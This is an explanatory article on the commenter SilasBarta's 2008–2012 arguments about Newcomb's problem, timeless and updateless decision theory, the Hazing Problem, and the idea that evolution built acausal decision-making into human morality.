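# SilasBarta's arguments on Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory, 2008–2012

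## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories in dispute

SilasBarta is the username of a commenter who argued about Newcomb's problem on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong between 2008 and 2012. The problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. SilasBarta held that the answer most specialists reject is the rational one, that evolution has built something like it into human morality, and that people face choices of the same form all the time. The main arguments appear in two LessWrong posts, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (August 2010) and *Real-world Newcomb-like Problems* (March 2011). The rest are in comment threads under other people's posts, many of them about the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote for both blogs.

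### The problem and its arithmetic

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) credits the physicist William Newcomb with the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick with introducing it to philosophy in 1969. In the version used on LessWrong, a superintelligence called Omega, which predicts people's choices very reliably, sets two boxes in front of you and leaves. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted you would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted you would take both. You can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

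| | Omega foresaw one-boxing (opaque box full) | Omega foresaw two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose Omega is right with probability p, whichever way you choose. If you take one box, you get the million whenever Omega is right, so your expected payoff is 1,000,000p. If you take both, you get $1,000 for certain and the million only when Omega is wrong, so your expected payoff is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). The expected payoffs are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), which criticizes SilasBarta among others, quotes the same threshold from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez.

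So the predictor needn't be a superintelligence. In *Newcomb's Problem*, an introduction on LessWrong whose comment thread SilasBarta joined, AdamBell (2010) calculated the expected payoffs when the predictor is someone who knows you well enough to guess right 80% of the time. They are $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. A commenter there proposed "James Omega", a man who watches you for a day before filling the boxes and has been right all 300 times so far. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after n straight successes as (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a probability of 301/302 that he is right about you. The expected payoffs are then about $996,700 for one box and $4,300 for both.

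These sums rely on the assumption that your choice bears on how likely the million is to be there, and two-boxers object to that assumption. By the time you choose, Omega has gone. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxers conclude that you should take both, because you can't affect which case you are in and you end up $1,000 better off in either. Decision theorists call this the dominance argument. Yudkowsky sharpens it by imagining that the opaque box has no back and that a friend looking in can already see whether the million is there.

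Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so a CDT agent uses the same probability q that the box is full for both options. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000q. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

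Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An EDT agent compares how likely the million is if she takes one box with how likely it is if she takes both. This is the calculation in p, and it favours taking one box for any reasonably accurate predictor.

EDT also has a problem, which Yudkowsky illustrates with chewing gum. In his example, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds a gene that makes people both chew gum and get abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing protects you whether or not you have the gene, but deciding to chew is evidence that you have it, so someone following EDT would give up the gum and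 its protection. Some defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which holds that you can already feel your craving for gum, so chewing gives you no further evidence about your genes. Yudkowsky notes that its proponents think the same defence leads to taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, in which case someone following EDT would chew the gum but miss out on the million.

Yudkowsky first tests whether the gum problem really differs from Newcomb's problem by asking whether a CDT agent would want to bind herself in advance. Before Omega makes its prediction, she would irrevocably resolve to take one box, because her resolution would cause Omega to fill it. She has no reason to resolve beforehand not to chew gum, since no resolution will change her genes.

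Most specialists in decision theory agree with CDT that one should take both boxes. The latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers is from 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of the 48 specialists favored two-boxing and 21% one-boxing. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives a closer split of 39% to 31% among 1,071 respondents from all fields, leaving out 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. In the 2009 survey, which AdamBell cites, the split among 31 specialists was 61% to 26%, but that survey drew on a narrower set of departments and counted answers differently, so the two surveys don't establish a trend. Most LessWrong users favored one-boxing, so SilasBarta agreed with the majority there and disagreed with most specialists.

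### Yudkowsky's standard of winning

Much of that local consensus goes back to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias in January 2008. The post argues for judging decision theories by the standard that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky did not present a decision theory there, but he said that he had one and that writing it up would take a small book.

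One-boxers had long taunted two-boxers with the question "why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually replied that Omega pays people for being irrational, so a rational person who meets it is simply out of luck. Yudkowsky answered that this complaint would be fair if Omega rewarded everyone born with a certain gene, whatever they chose. It would also be fair if Omega rewarded people for listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order, but refused the prize to anyone who reached the same option by other reasoning. But Omega puts the million in the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whatever their reasoning, so on this view only the choice to two-box keeps a two-boxer from the money.

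The post also quotes a reply from the philosopher James Joyce, who in a book defending CDT imagined Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Joyce argued that Rachel can wish she were the type to refuse, because people of that type get better options. But that wish doesn't mean she should refuse the $1,000 in front of her, he argued, since she isn't that type and the million was never going to be in her account. Yudkowsky answered, "Just do the act you envy," because Rachel envies only Irene's choice, and anyone can make that choice.

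This seems to depend on whether Rachel's type is separate from her choice. If the predictor looked at some fixed trait that only correlates with refusing, Joyce has the stronger argument. If the predictor foresaw the choice itself, then being the refusing type just means refusing, and Rachel's appeal to her type sounds more like a description of her decision than an excuse for it. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no knockdown argument against CDT, but he pointed out that its defenders already agree you should precommit to one box if you can. He inferred that an AI running CDT would turn itself into a one-boxer if it could rewrite its own code and expected to meet Omega.

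Success is also a less decisive test than the taunt suggests. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, denies that the riches of EDT agents in Newcomb problems vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalize. Greene also accepts, as a review of the essay's parent volume, *Newcomb's Problem*, points out, that if we judge dispositions to choose by how well they pay, we should take one box even when both are transparent. Such an agent would see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and leave the thousand. Some readers will take that as a reason to give up the standard.

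### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory (TDT), which he had previously withheld, in the August 2009 LessWrong post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and described it fully in the 2010 paper. Under TDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of the computation you run, wherever that computation is run or predicted.

Timeless decision theory starts from causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. If you know everything upstream of two events, and neither causes the other, then learning about one should give you no further information about the other. Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are both set to multiply 123 by 456. You know how each is built and what state it is in, so on the usual reading their displays should be independent given what you know. But you haven't worked out the answer. When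 someone tells you that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you conclude at once that the Venus calculator does too, before any signal could have crossed between the planets.

The graph must therefore lack something, which Yudkowsky thinks is the answer to the sum. Both displays depend on that answer. It is a fixed fact of arithmetic, but you are uncertain about it, which he calls logical uncertainty. He adds a node for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each machine that performs it.

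A decision is the output of a computation too, one that happens to run in your head. If Omega predicts you by working out what that computation yields, then the node for its result has two arrows leaving it, one to Omega's prediction yesterday and one to your hand today. To weigh an option, you set the node to that option and follow both arrows. Set it to "one box" and the box is full, so you leave with $1,000,000. Set it to "both" and the box is empty, so you leave with $1,000. In symbols, a TDT agent picks the action A with the highest value of

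Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

summed over the possible outcomes O, where "□→" means "if this were so, that would be so". A CDT agent does a similar sum but sets the node for the physical act, which has no arrow to the box.

Unlike an EDT agent, a TDT agent chews the gum. Its gene doesn't depend on the output of its decision computation, so changing that node doesn't change the gene. TDT agents who know that they reason alike also cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

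Timeless decision theory has considerable gaps, several of which Yudkowsky listed. He had no settled way to draw the causal graph when one computation is only uncertainly correlated with another, or reasons about another without simulating it in detail. This matters a good deal for SilasBarta's arguments, because people who predict us in ordinary life judge us by our faces and our records, and it is not obvious that anything in their heads counts as our decision computation.

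A commenter under the 2009 post also found a case where TDT seems to lose. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs running TDT, which assign equal probability to yours running TDT or CDT. Their expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. A TDT program then cooperates too and earns 5, while a CDT program defects and earns 6. Yudkowsky's reply saves the claim for TDT by narrowing it. He said he had designed TDT for dilemmas in which Omega responds to what you decide, whereas these opponents respond to how your decision depends on theirs.

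### Paying for what you already have

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named for the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who can predict what people will do will take the traveller to town only if the traveller is going to pay on arrival. Once in town, a CDT agent would keep the money because paying would cause nothing good. An EDT agent would also keep it, because she would already know that she was safe and paying would bring her no better news. The driver foresees this and leaves them both in the desert. Yudkowsky lists the case among those that defeat CDT and EDT and that TDT solves. A TDT agent pays because she treats her decision in town as settling what the driver foresaw. In SilasBarta's version, the driver is Omega and the price is one cent from your bank account, set absurdly low to bring out the intuition that of course you should pay. Unlike the agent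 in Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker already has the benefit and can see it when deciding whether to pay.

Vladimir Nesov posted a further problem, counterfactual mugging, on LessWrong in March 2009. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. A TDT agent takes the result into account, concludes that it can no longer win the $10,000, and refuses. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. Before the toss, paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and refusing had an expected value of zero. A UDT agent therefore pays, knowing that it will get nothing in return in this world. Yudkowsky acknowledged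 that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems this way.

SilasBarta took terms for such cases from chapter 7 of Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which distinguishes two ways a choice can serve a goal. In a causal means-end link, which SilasBarta abbreviates as CaMEL, the choice brings the goal about. In a subjunctive acausal means-end link, or SAMEL, the choice serves the goal without causing it. "Subjunctive" refers to the "would" in "if I took one box, the million would be there". There is no SAMEL between the gum and the gene, because you would have the same gene whichever way you chose.

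Drescher thinks that we tend to call people ethical when their actions implicitly respect acausal links, and selfish when they consider only causal ones. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* illustrates this with ice cream. Choosing a flavour ordinarily involves only causal links. SilasBarta argues that if eating your favourite flavour would shorten a stranger's life, the choice also involves an acausal link, because choosing it anyway suggests that other people in your position will do the same, and already have, for the same reason.

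## Why SilasBarta held that one-boxing is rational

Few comments on Newcomb's problem from 2008 and 2009 are both firmly dated and attributed to SilasBarta, so the argument is easiest to trace from August 2010. That month, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2010) challenged the view, shared by Yudkowsky and much of LessWrong, that it is rational to act on the dispositions you would wish to have. SilasBarta joined the thread to defend that assumption.

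### Useful dispositions and foolish acts

Chappell associates the assumption with the philosopher David Gauthier and takes the counterarguments from Parfit. We can easily invent cases in which being irrational benefits you. A demon might scan your brain and torture you if your rationality exceeds some low threshold, or someone might reward you each time you sincerely believe the conclusion of a fallacy. You would benefit from becoming less rational, but the reward wouldn't make the fallacy good reasoning. So if we look for the agents who end up rich, as Yudkowsky recommends, we may learn which dispositions are beneficial without learning which acts are reasonable.

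Chappell also thinks Yudkowsky misdescribes Rachel, the two-boxer who envies Irene's million. On Chappell's account, Rachel wants to have Irene's disposition, so that the predictor fills the box, and then to take both boxes unpredictably. But a reliable predictor would foresee that too, so Rachel is wishing for a predictor that fails in her case.

The main example adapts a story of Parfit's. Everyone can see that Tom is disposed to carry out his threats, however much doing so harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe obeys. Joe then takes a pill that gives him an equally visible disposition to ignore threats, whatever the consequences. The next day Tom sees this and leaves him alone. Later, a glitch in Tom's mind makes him threaten Joe anyway, Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off. Chappell concludes that Joe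 did well to acquire the disposition but was foolish to act on it.

SilasBarta answered that Chappell had described a kind of failure that TDT and UDT need not avoid. Both theories are for situations where the outcome depends on what you would do, not why. The demon punishes a way of thinking, whatever act it leads to. It is much like the being Yudkowsky had already set aside, which rewards people for choosing alphabetically. SilasBarta granted that a theory such as "always jump off the nearest cliff" will win in a few narrow circumstances, but said "it won't win on average".

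This answers the examples of the demon and the rewarded fallacy, but not the example of Joe. SilasBarta said that no action formed the basis of the failure in Chappell's examples, but in Joe's case one does, because he ignored the threat. Tom doesn't care why Joe ignored it. If Joe had done so because he was deaf, he would still have died.

The appeal to averages gives SilasBarta a better answer. Suppose, for illustration, that Tom would make 1,000 demands over the years if Joe gave in to them, and that Joe considers his death a million times worse than shining a pair of shoes. Judged in advance, ignoring threats is then the better policy if the chance of a fatal glitch is below one in a thousand. In that case, Joe chose a good policy and was unlucky. If the chance were higher, a UDT agent would never have adopted the policy.

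Chappell can reply that this only justifies taking the pill. Once the bomb is in front of him, Joe can work out that he faces a glitch, since Tom doesn't deliberately threaten people known to ignore threats, and so Joe should shine the shoes. But Joe could reason this way about every threat he received. If he did, he would no longer be someone who ignores threats, and Tom would start threatening him on purpose. This is why the policy can't include an exception for glitches, though some people may still doubt that Joe acts rationally in dying for it.

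Three months earlier, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2010) had raised a case that SilasBarta's distinction doesn't exclude, in which an evil two-boxing philosopher becomes dictator and kills everyone who isn't disposed to two-box. Someone in that world does better as a two-boxer, just as someone facing Omega does better as a one-boxer. Pruss inferred that for each theory there are worlds in which you should adopt the rival disposition, so CDT has little or no special disadvantage.

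A disposition to two-box is a fact about what you would do, so the dictator isn't simply punishing a way of thinking. But UDT doesn't require one-boxing in every world. A UDT agent who thought such dictators likely enough would two-box and survive. The symmetry Pruss describes therefore holds better between two fixed habits than between CDT and UDT. A CDT agent who wants the million has to change her disposition before Omega looks, whereas a UDT agent can follow the theory she already has.

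### Perplexed's objection to Omega

A commenter called Perplexed argued in Chappell's thread from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Perplexed said that the agents in these examples need the other player to believe they will follow a particular strategy, but don't need to be irrational. Once the other player believes this and adjusts, following that strategy becomes the agents' best response. The players are then in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. According to Perplexed, irrationality looks necessary only because the other player is practically omniscient, so nobody can seem irrational without being irrational.

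Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar allowance in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), an essay on a later theory related to TDT. In one case, a man would rather pay hush money than expose his blackmailer, because exposing her would hurt him more. She knows this, so she blackmails him. He would be better off if he were irrational, or at least if she knew him to be.

SilasBarta didn't think this was the real problem, since Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker also have a predictor nobody can fool. The equilibrium account fits Newcomb's problem badly because, by the dominance argument, one-boxing is never a best response to what Omega has done.

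Perplexed's larger complaint was that Omega is impossible. Citing the physicist E. T. Jaynes, Perplexed warned against calculating probabilities on the assumption that something impossible is true. Perplexed thought standard decision theory was correct, and that anyone who disliked its answers to one-off puzzles should replace the puzzles with repeated games, or with games in which observers may deal with the player later. Perplexed challenged the others to produce a scenario with nothing impossible in it where a revised theory did better.

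Perplexed also asked about choosing by coin toss. Some versions of the problem forbid this. Another commenter suggested that Omega could leave the box empty for anyone who randomized, or put in $1,000,000r for someone who one-boxes with probability r. Under the second rule, your expected payoff is $1,000,000r + $1,000(1 − r). This is $500,500 with a fair coin, and it is highest if you one-box for certain.

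Others pointed out that people predict each other all the time. They choose presents their friends will like, and they don't give spider-themed horror films to people who are afraid of spiders. One commenter predicted that Perplexed would post again, and was right. Another replaced Omega with an ordinary driver who has Internet access, and asked what Perplexed would do after a rescue in the desert. If you say publicly that you wouldn't pay, the driver may find your answer and leave you there. If you say you would pay while planning not to, you are lying. Perplexed was happy to pay, but thought standard theory already explained why, since you never know who might see you act selfishly and how that could hurt you later. That seems right when others might learn what you did, because reputation is an ordinary effect of your actions and CDT already takes it into account. But this explanation doesn't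 help with a choice that nobody will ever hear about.

Perplexed came to accept that people have different intuitions about which artificial cases are useful. Perplexed considered Parfit's Hitchhiker an admirable teaching tool, but compared Newcomb's problem to asking what happens when an irresistible force meets an immovable object. It is hard to see why only the first would be useful, because the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker has to predict a choice just as Omega does.

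SilasBarta's best reply to this kind of objection came in a later thread, after a commenter complained that you could solve such problems as one-off decisions only by believing in a mysterious "acausal influence". SilasBarta suggested playing Omega yourself, against a computer program. You read the program's code, or run a copy of it, and put the million in the opaque box if the program is going to take only that box. When the programs then play, the one-boxers end up with more money. The code causes both your prediction and the program's move, so every influence runs forward in time, even though the winning programs behave exactly as if they believed in an acausal influence.

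This shows that a reliable predictor is possible, at least when the player is a program, and that one-boxing doesn't need backward causation. If the program had taken both boxes, you would have left the opaque box empty, but only because you would have read different code. As *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* argues, a different choice can go with a different past without having caused it.

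Two-boxers can accept all of this, because under CDT a programmer should write a one-boxing program, just as a person should precommit. The dispute is over what the program should do once it is running. SilasBarta's example identifies the program you should want to write, but Chappell asked whether such a program also chooses rationally.

A later case comes closer to what Perplexed asked for. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets a buyer take one or neither. She has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so a CDT agent gives at least one of them a 50% or higher chance of holding the money, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys it. But whichever box the agent buys contains $3 only 25% of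 the time, so the agent loses 25 cents on average. The seller needs no supernatural powers. The agent also cannot complain, as two-boxers do about Omega, that others had better options, because it could have kept its money by refusing to buy.

### The Hazing Problem

SilasBarta also proposed the Hazing Problem, a real-life version of counterfactual mugging without a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you to pay after a coin has landed badly. In the Hazing Problem, each person in a line decides whether to haze (abuse) the next person and cannot punish the previous one. Everyone would most like to avoid being hazed, but those who are hazed would rather haze the next person than not. The question is whether you should haze the next person if the previous one hazed you.

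SilasBarta gave only this ranking, so the payoffs used here are illustrative. Escaping is worth 0, suffering and passing it on −10, and suffering and stopping −12. The table shows these payoffs for ten people who come after whoever might start the practice, assuming that nobody restarts it once it has stopped.

| What happens | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hazes | −10 for each of the ten | −100 |
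| The fifth person stops | −10 for each of the first four, −12 for the fifth, 0 for the rest | −52 |
| Nobody ever hazes | 0 for each of the ten | 0 |

SilasBarta's reason for the fifth person to stop is that people who would all refuse to haze never suffer hazing. Replacing −12 with −1,000 makes no difference to this argument, because nobody receives that payoff in a line where everyone refuses. The fifth person loses 2 by stopping and saves the others a great deal, but this benefit to others can't be the reason to stop, because the preferences in the problem include no concern for other people.

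SilasBarta was confident about what two of the four decision theories recommend. A UDT agent never hazes, because that is the best policy to have adopted beforehand. A CDT agent treats the hazing it has suffered as fixed, so it hazes to save 2. SilasBarta thought an EDT agent would probably haze too, since it would rather learn that it had passed the hazing on.

It was less clear what timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends. SilasBarta expected a TDT agent to reason that if people in its position thought it best to refuse, nobody would have hazed it, so it could ignore what it would lose by refusing. But SilasBarta also claimed that the hazing problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, in which a TDT agent doesn't pay.

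A commenter resolved this by arguing that, for a TDT agent, the Hazing Problem is much more like the prisoner's dilemma. In counterfactual mugging, your decision doesn't affect how the coin fell. But in the Hazing Problem, your predecessor made the same kind of decision, and if you reason alike, your decision determines both. The commenter compared this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A TDT agent who sees that the second box is empty still considers the case in which it is full, because Omega's prediction depended on the same decision. This supports SilasBarta's guess about TDT but counts against the claim that the two problems match.

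Another commenter thought that the order of events broke the symmetry, as it would if one prisoner heard the other's answer before choosing. The reply was that TDT agents do what they would have wanted to precommit to, so the second prisoner cooperates with a first who has cooperated, because the first would not have done so otherwise. The commenter said that this had become Parfit's Hitchhiker with a driver who picks up everybody, and that people in the hazing line have no way to repay those who came before them. The argument for cooperating also doesn't apply if the first player is a rock that always "cooperates". A TDT agent should betray the rock, since it would have done the same whatever the agent decided.

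That limit is a problem for SilasBarta. If you are going to refuse, a predecessor who reasoned exactly as you do would also have refused and not hazed you. So the hazing is evidence that your predecessor reasons differently, and if that is true, you lose 2 by refusing and gain nothing. A UDT agent ignores this evidence and keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, which puts it in the same position as Joe when Tom threatens him by mistake.

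A commenter used standard game theory to raise a further objection, that SilasBarta's ranking doesn't specify whether people who escaped hazing would like to haze the next person. If they have even a slight preference against it, the only Nash equilibrium is one in which people haze if and only if they were hazed themselves. The first person wasn't, so the practice never starts. If they slightly prefer to haze, everyone hazes regardless. The commenter suspected that the problem was unstable as SilasBarta had stated it, and didn't know what followed for UDT. One consequence is that CDT agents don't always do worse than UDT agents, since a whole line of CDT agents with the slight preference against hazing would also score 0.

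### Losing branches and weak correlations

In another thread SilasBarta described what these problems have in common. You could have been in a winning or a losing branch, and you have learned that you are in a losing one. You can still gain a little there, but only by taking more from versions of yourself in branches that could have won. These are branches of a decision diagram, so the argument doesn't rely on parallel worlds. When someone objected that the hitchhiker makes this kind of gain in the winning branch, SilasBarta agreed and said the description wasn't meant to cover that case.

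One participant suggested that the real downside was a greater chance of losing in similar situations later. But these are one-off choices, so no later loss can explain why you should give anything up. The choices test whom you should count as relevant to your decision, including people other than you or people who exist only in a branch that never happened.

Another participant objected that the person who hazed you is not a version of you, and that a random hazer's incentives, preferences and way of deciding are unlikely to match yours closely. SilasBarta replied that having the same incentives and preferences matters more than being the same person, and that the strength of a correlation depends partly on whether people believe in it. SilasBarta conceded that real hazers might be too poorly correlated for the argument to work. But even perfectly correlated agents could condemn themselves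 to endless hazing if their decision theory gave different answers in different branches. Doubting a particular correlation is also different from believing that only outcomes in the current period matter. SilasBarta connected that belief with a blind spot that Yudkowsky had identified in CDT.

The illustrative payoffs show how strong the correlation needs to be. Suppose your predecessor follows the same policy as you with probability c, and otherwise hazes you whatever your policy is. If your policy is to haze, you get −10 either way. If your policy is to refuse, you get 0 with probability c and −12 otherwise, for an average of −12(1 − c). Refusing is better when c is more than one in six, so a weak correlation is enough. But if being hazed and then refusing were worth −100 instead of −12, c would have to be above 90%. SilasBarta's claim that the loss from stopping makes no difference is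 therefore true only when the correlation is perfect.

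## How evolution could favour minds that one-box

You can feel that the traveller in Parfit's Hitchhiker ought to pay without having heard of acausal links. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta argued that evolution produced this feeling, and our moral intuitions generally, by favouring minds that will give something up in return for a benefit they have already received.

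In SilasBarta's one-cent version of the story, you and Omega never speak, so you can't promise anything. Omega leaves people who wouldn't pay in the desert, so everyone who wakes up safe will pay. SilasBarta called this kind of situation a Parfitian filter.

Genes roughly encode how their bearers make decisions. If a lineage repeatedly faces Parfitian filters, only genes that build minds that would pay their rescuer will survive. SilasBarta's example is parental care. Parents give up a great deal to raise children, but those without a strong enough desire to do it leave few descendants, so people alive today have mostly inherited the desire. Some readers couldn't see what this had to do with hitchhikers, so SilasBarta added a note explaining that natural selection corresponds to Omega, and the mind passed from one generation to the next corresponds to the hitchhiker.

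### What makes a filter Parfitian

A commenter asked whether natural selection also acts as a Parfitian filter when it weeds out animals that ignore the colour of ripening fruit. SilasBarta said it doesn't, because choosing ripe fruit causes an animal to eat better, so even an animal that cares only about itself can see the point of it. A filter is Parfitian only if the behaviour it rewards would look pointless to a self-interested agent who counted only causal benefits.

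The same commenter doubted that parental care resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker, arguing that nobody examines anyone in parenthood, and that people who received care as children pass it on to their own children instead of repaying whoever helped them. SilasBarta replied that natural selection needn't be an agent, or the same party throughout, as long as it has the same effect as Omega.

Omega, though, rescues the hitchhiker because of what she herself will do, while a child receives care because of what its parents are like. The child's own future conduct as a parent is relevant only because it shares their genes. Parental care therefore looks more like the line in the Hazing Problem, where each person faces a choice that someone else faced before them. Another commenter described it roughly as a choice between taking a small prize yourself and giving your children a much larger one, where your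 children resemble you and will probably choose as you do when their turn comes. The commenter thought this wasn't quite Parfit's Hitchhiker, but was close enough to give the same result.

The commenter who had asked about fruit also proposed a test. Hitchhikers don't pay a driver who never picked them up. So if parents make sacrifices for their children even though their own parents made none, they probably just value their children. SilasBarta accepted this for the first animal to look after its young, whose behaviour could only have come from a random change. In later generations, SilasBarta said, each parent acts as it would if it recognized the acausal link. By the commenter's test, devoted parents who were themselves neglected as children are evidence against SilasBarta's view. But their genes may still come from a long line of parents who did care.

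### Values or decision theory

SilasBarta gave two rival explanations for each of three kinds of behaviour. The first appeals to what people value, and the second to how they decide. Economists represent what someone values with a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the person wants them.

| Behaviour | Explanation from values | Explanation from decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| The rescued hitchhiker pays | 1a: The survivor values Omega's having the cent more than keeping it | 1b: The survivor values only their own benefit, but is limited to decision theories that pass the filter |
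| Parents care for their children | 2a: Parents value both themselves and their children | 2b: Parents value only themselves, but are limited to decision theories that survive natural selection |
| Partners in crime stay silent | 3a: Each values the other's welfare as well as their own | 3b: Each values only their own welfare, but is limited to decision theories that survived past social and biological filters |

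SilasBarta claimed that a purely self-interested agent with a good enough decision theory would act as loving parents do, so an explanation of parents' behaviour needn't include love as a separate basic value. This was not a claim that parents don't love their children.

According to SilasBarta, 1a and 1b predict the same behaviour, but 1b is better because it assumes less. The limit that 1b places on which decision theories are possible also holds under 1a, because anyone who passed the filter must have had a decision theory capable of passing it. Explanation 1a then adds the odd assumption that the survivor values Omega for its own sake. SilasBarta applied the same reasoning to parents.

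A commenter replied that valuing one's children isn't an extra assumption either, because natural selection would favour parents who do. This seems right, and it follows SilasBarta's own rule that the implications of an existing assumption don't count as further assumptions. If selection limits parents to decision theories that survive, it also limits them to utility functions that survive. A causal decision theorist who cares only for herself neglects her children, and evolution can fix that by changing either her values or her decision theory. SilasBarta answered that selection favours whatever makes parents provide care, and that this alone doesn't settle which of the two changed. That is a fair answer, but it favours neither explanation.

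Another commenter guessed that evolution, being short-sighted, had made a "quick hack" to the utility function instead of improving the decision theory. A more sympathetic reader was virtually certain that evolution had sometimes changed the payoffs as well as the decision theory.

SilasBarta's explanation could still be the simpler one if a single way of deciding accounted for many behaviours. People who explain behaviour by values have to add a new value for each case, such as honour, gratitude or not betraying friends, whereas respect for acausal links might cover them all. But SilasBarta conceded in the comments that a general tendency to act on acausal links probably isn't the same mental machinery that makes people look after their children. If each case needs its own machinery, the explanation loses much of its simplicity.

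### Greene's subjects

SilasBarta next applied the idea to Joshua Greene's Princeton dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality* (2002). (This is not the Greene who wrote on success-first decision theories.) Greene discusses experiments in which people judge a moral dilemma and then give their reasons. They usually point to some bad consequence that the experimenters have explicitly ruled out. One dilemma involves incest between siblings that harms nobody. When the subjects run out of reasons, they stick to their judgment and say things like "I just know it's wrong."

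Greene takes this as a sign that people rely too much on poor intuitions. SilasBarta offered another interpretation. If some of the best choices cause no future benefit, people who make them won't be able to name one. And if our ancestors acted on acausal links long before they could reflect on their reasons, we should expect people to insist on these choices without being able to defend them, and to put them in a special category called morality. SilasBarta quoted Drescher's suggestion that when we don't recognize an acausal link, we feel instead that other people simply deserve to be treated well, or badly in the case of retribution.

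This is an attractive account of the hitchhiker, but it doesn't fit incest very well. An aversion to incest could have evolved because inbreeding harms children, which is an ordinary causal effect. People would then still feel the aversion when a story rules out children, much as they enjoy sweet things that do them no good. A commenter in an earlier LessWrong discussion of the dissertation suggested a simpler explanation, that the subjects were just unprepared. Most people would also struggle to prove to a skilled opponent that the earth is round, but they would still believe it.

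SilasBarta acknowledged that people who fall back on moral principles don't always choose well. The argument also doesn't challenge much of Greene's case. Greene argues on metaphysical grounds that there are no moral truths, and uses psychology and evolution to explain why there seem to be.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma again

In his 2008 post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky complains that the usual story about two prisoners is a fake. Each prisoner faces a year in jail, and testifying takes a year off your own sentence and adds two to your partner's. A selfish prisoner should therefore testify whatever the other does, even though both serve two years if both testify and only one if both stay silent. But Yudkowsky says people can't really pretend to be selfish, so most of us would rather both stay silent than go free while our partner serves three years.

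To get a real dilemma, Yudkowsky replaces the partner with a paperclip maximizer, which wants only to increase the number of paperclips in its universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the substance that could cure them can also be made into paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the maximizer gains two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion live and the maximizer gains none. If only the maximizer defects, all four billion die and it gains three. If both defect, one billion live and it gains one.

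SilasBarta had agreed with Yudkowsky about the prisoners, but now suggested that the usual payoffs could be right. Perhaps each prisoner wants only a short sentence, but has inherited a decision theory that does well in such dilemmas, and experiences its output as the feeling that betrayal is "just wrong".

The two accounts predict different behaviour, at least for prisoners who work out what to do. Testifying takes one year off your sentence and adds two to your partner's. If you value your partner's years more than half as much as your own, you should stay silent whatever your partner does. If you are selfish but count acausal links, your choice depends on the probability c that your partner chooses as you do. If c is the same whichever choice you make, you serve 3 − 2c years on average by staying silent and 2c by testifying, so silence is better only when c is above 75%. Caring prisoners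 should therefore stay silent to protect a friend even if the friend thinks nothing like them, whereas selfish prisoners should do so even for a stranger, provided the stranger thinks exactly as they do.

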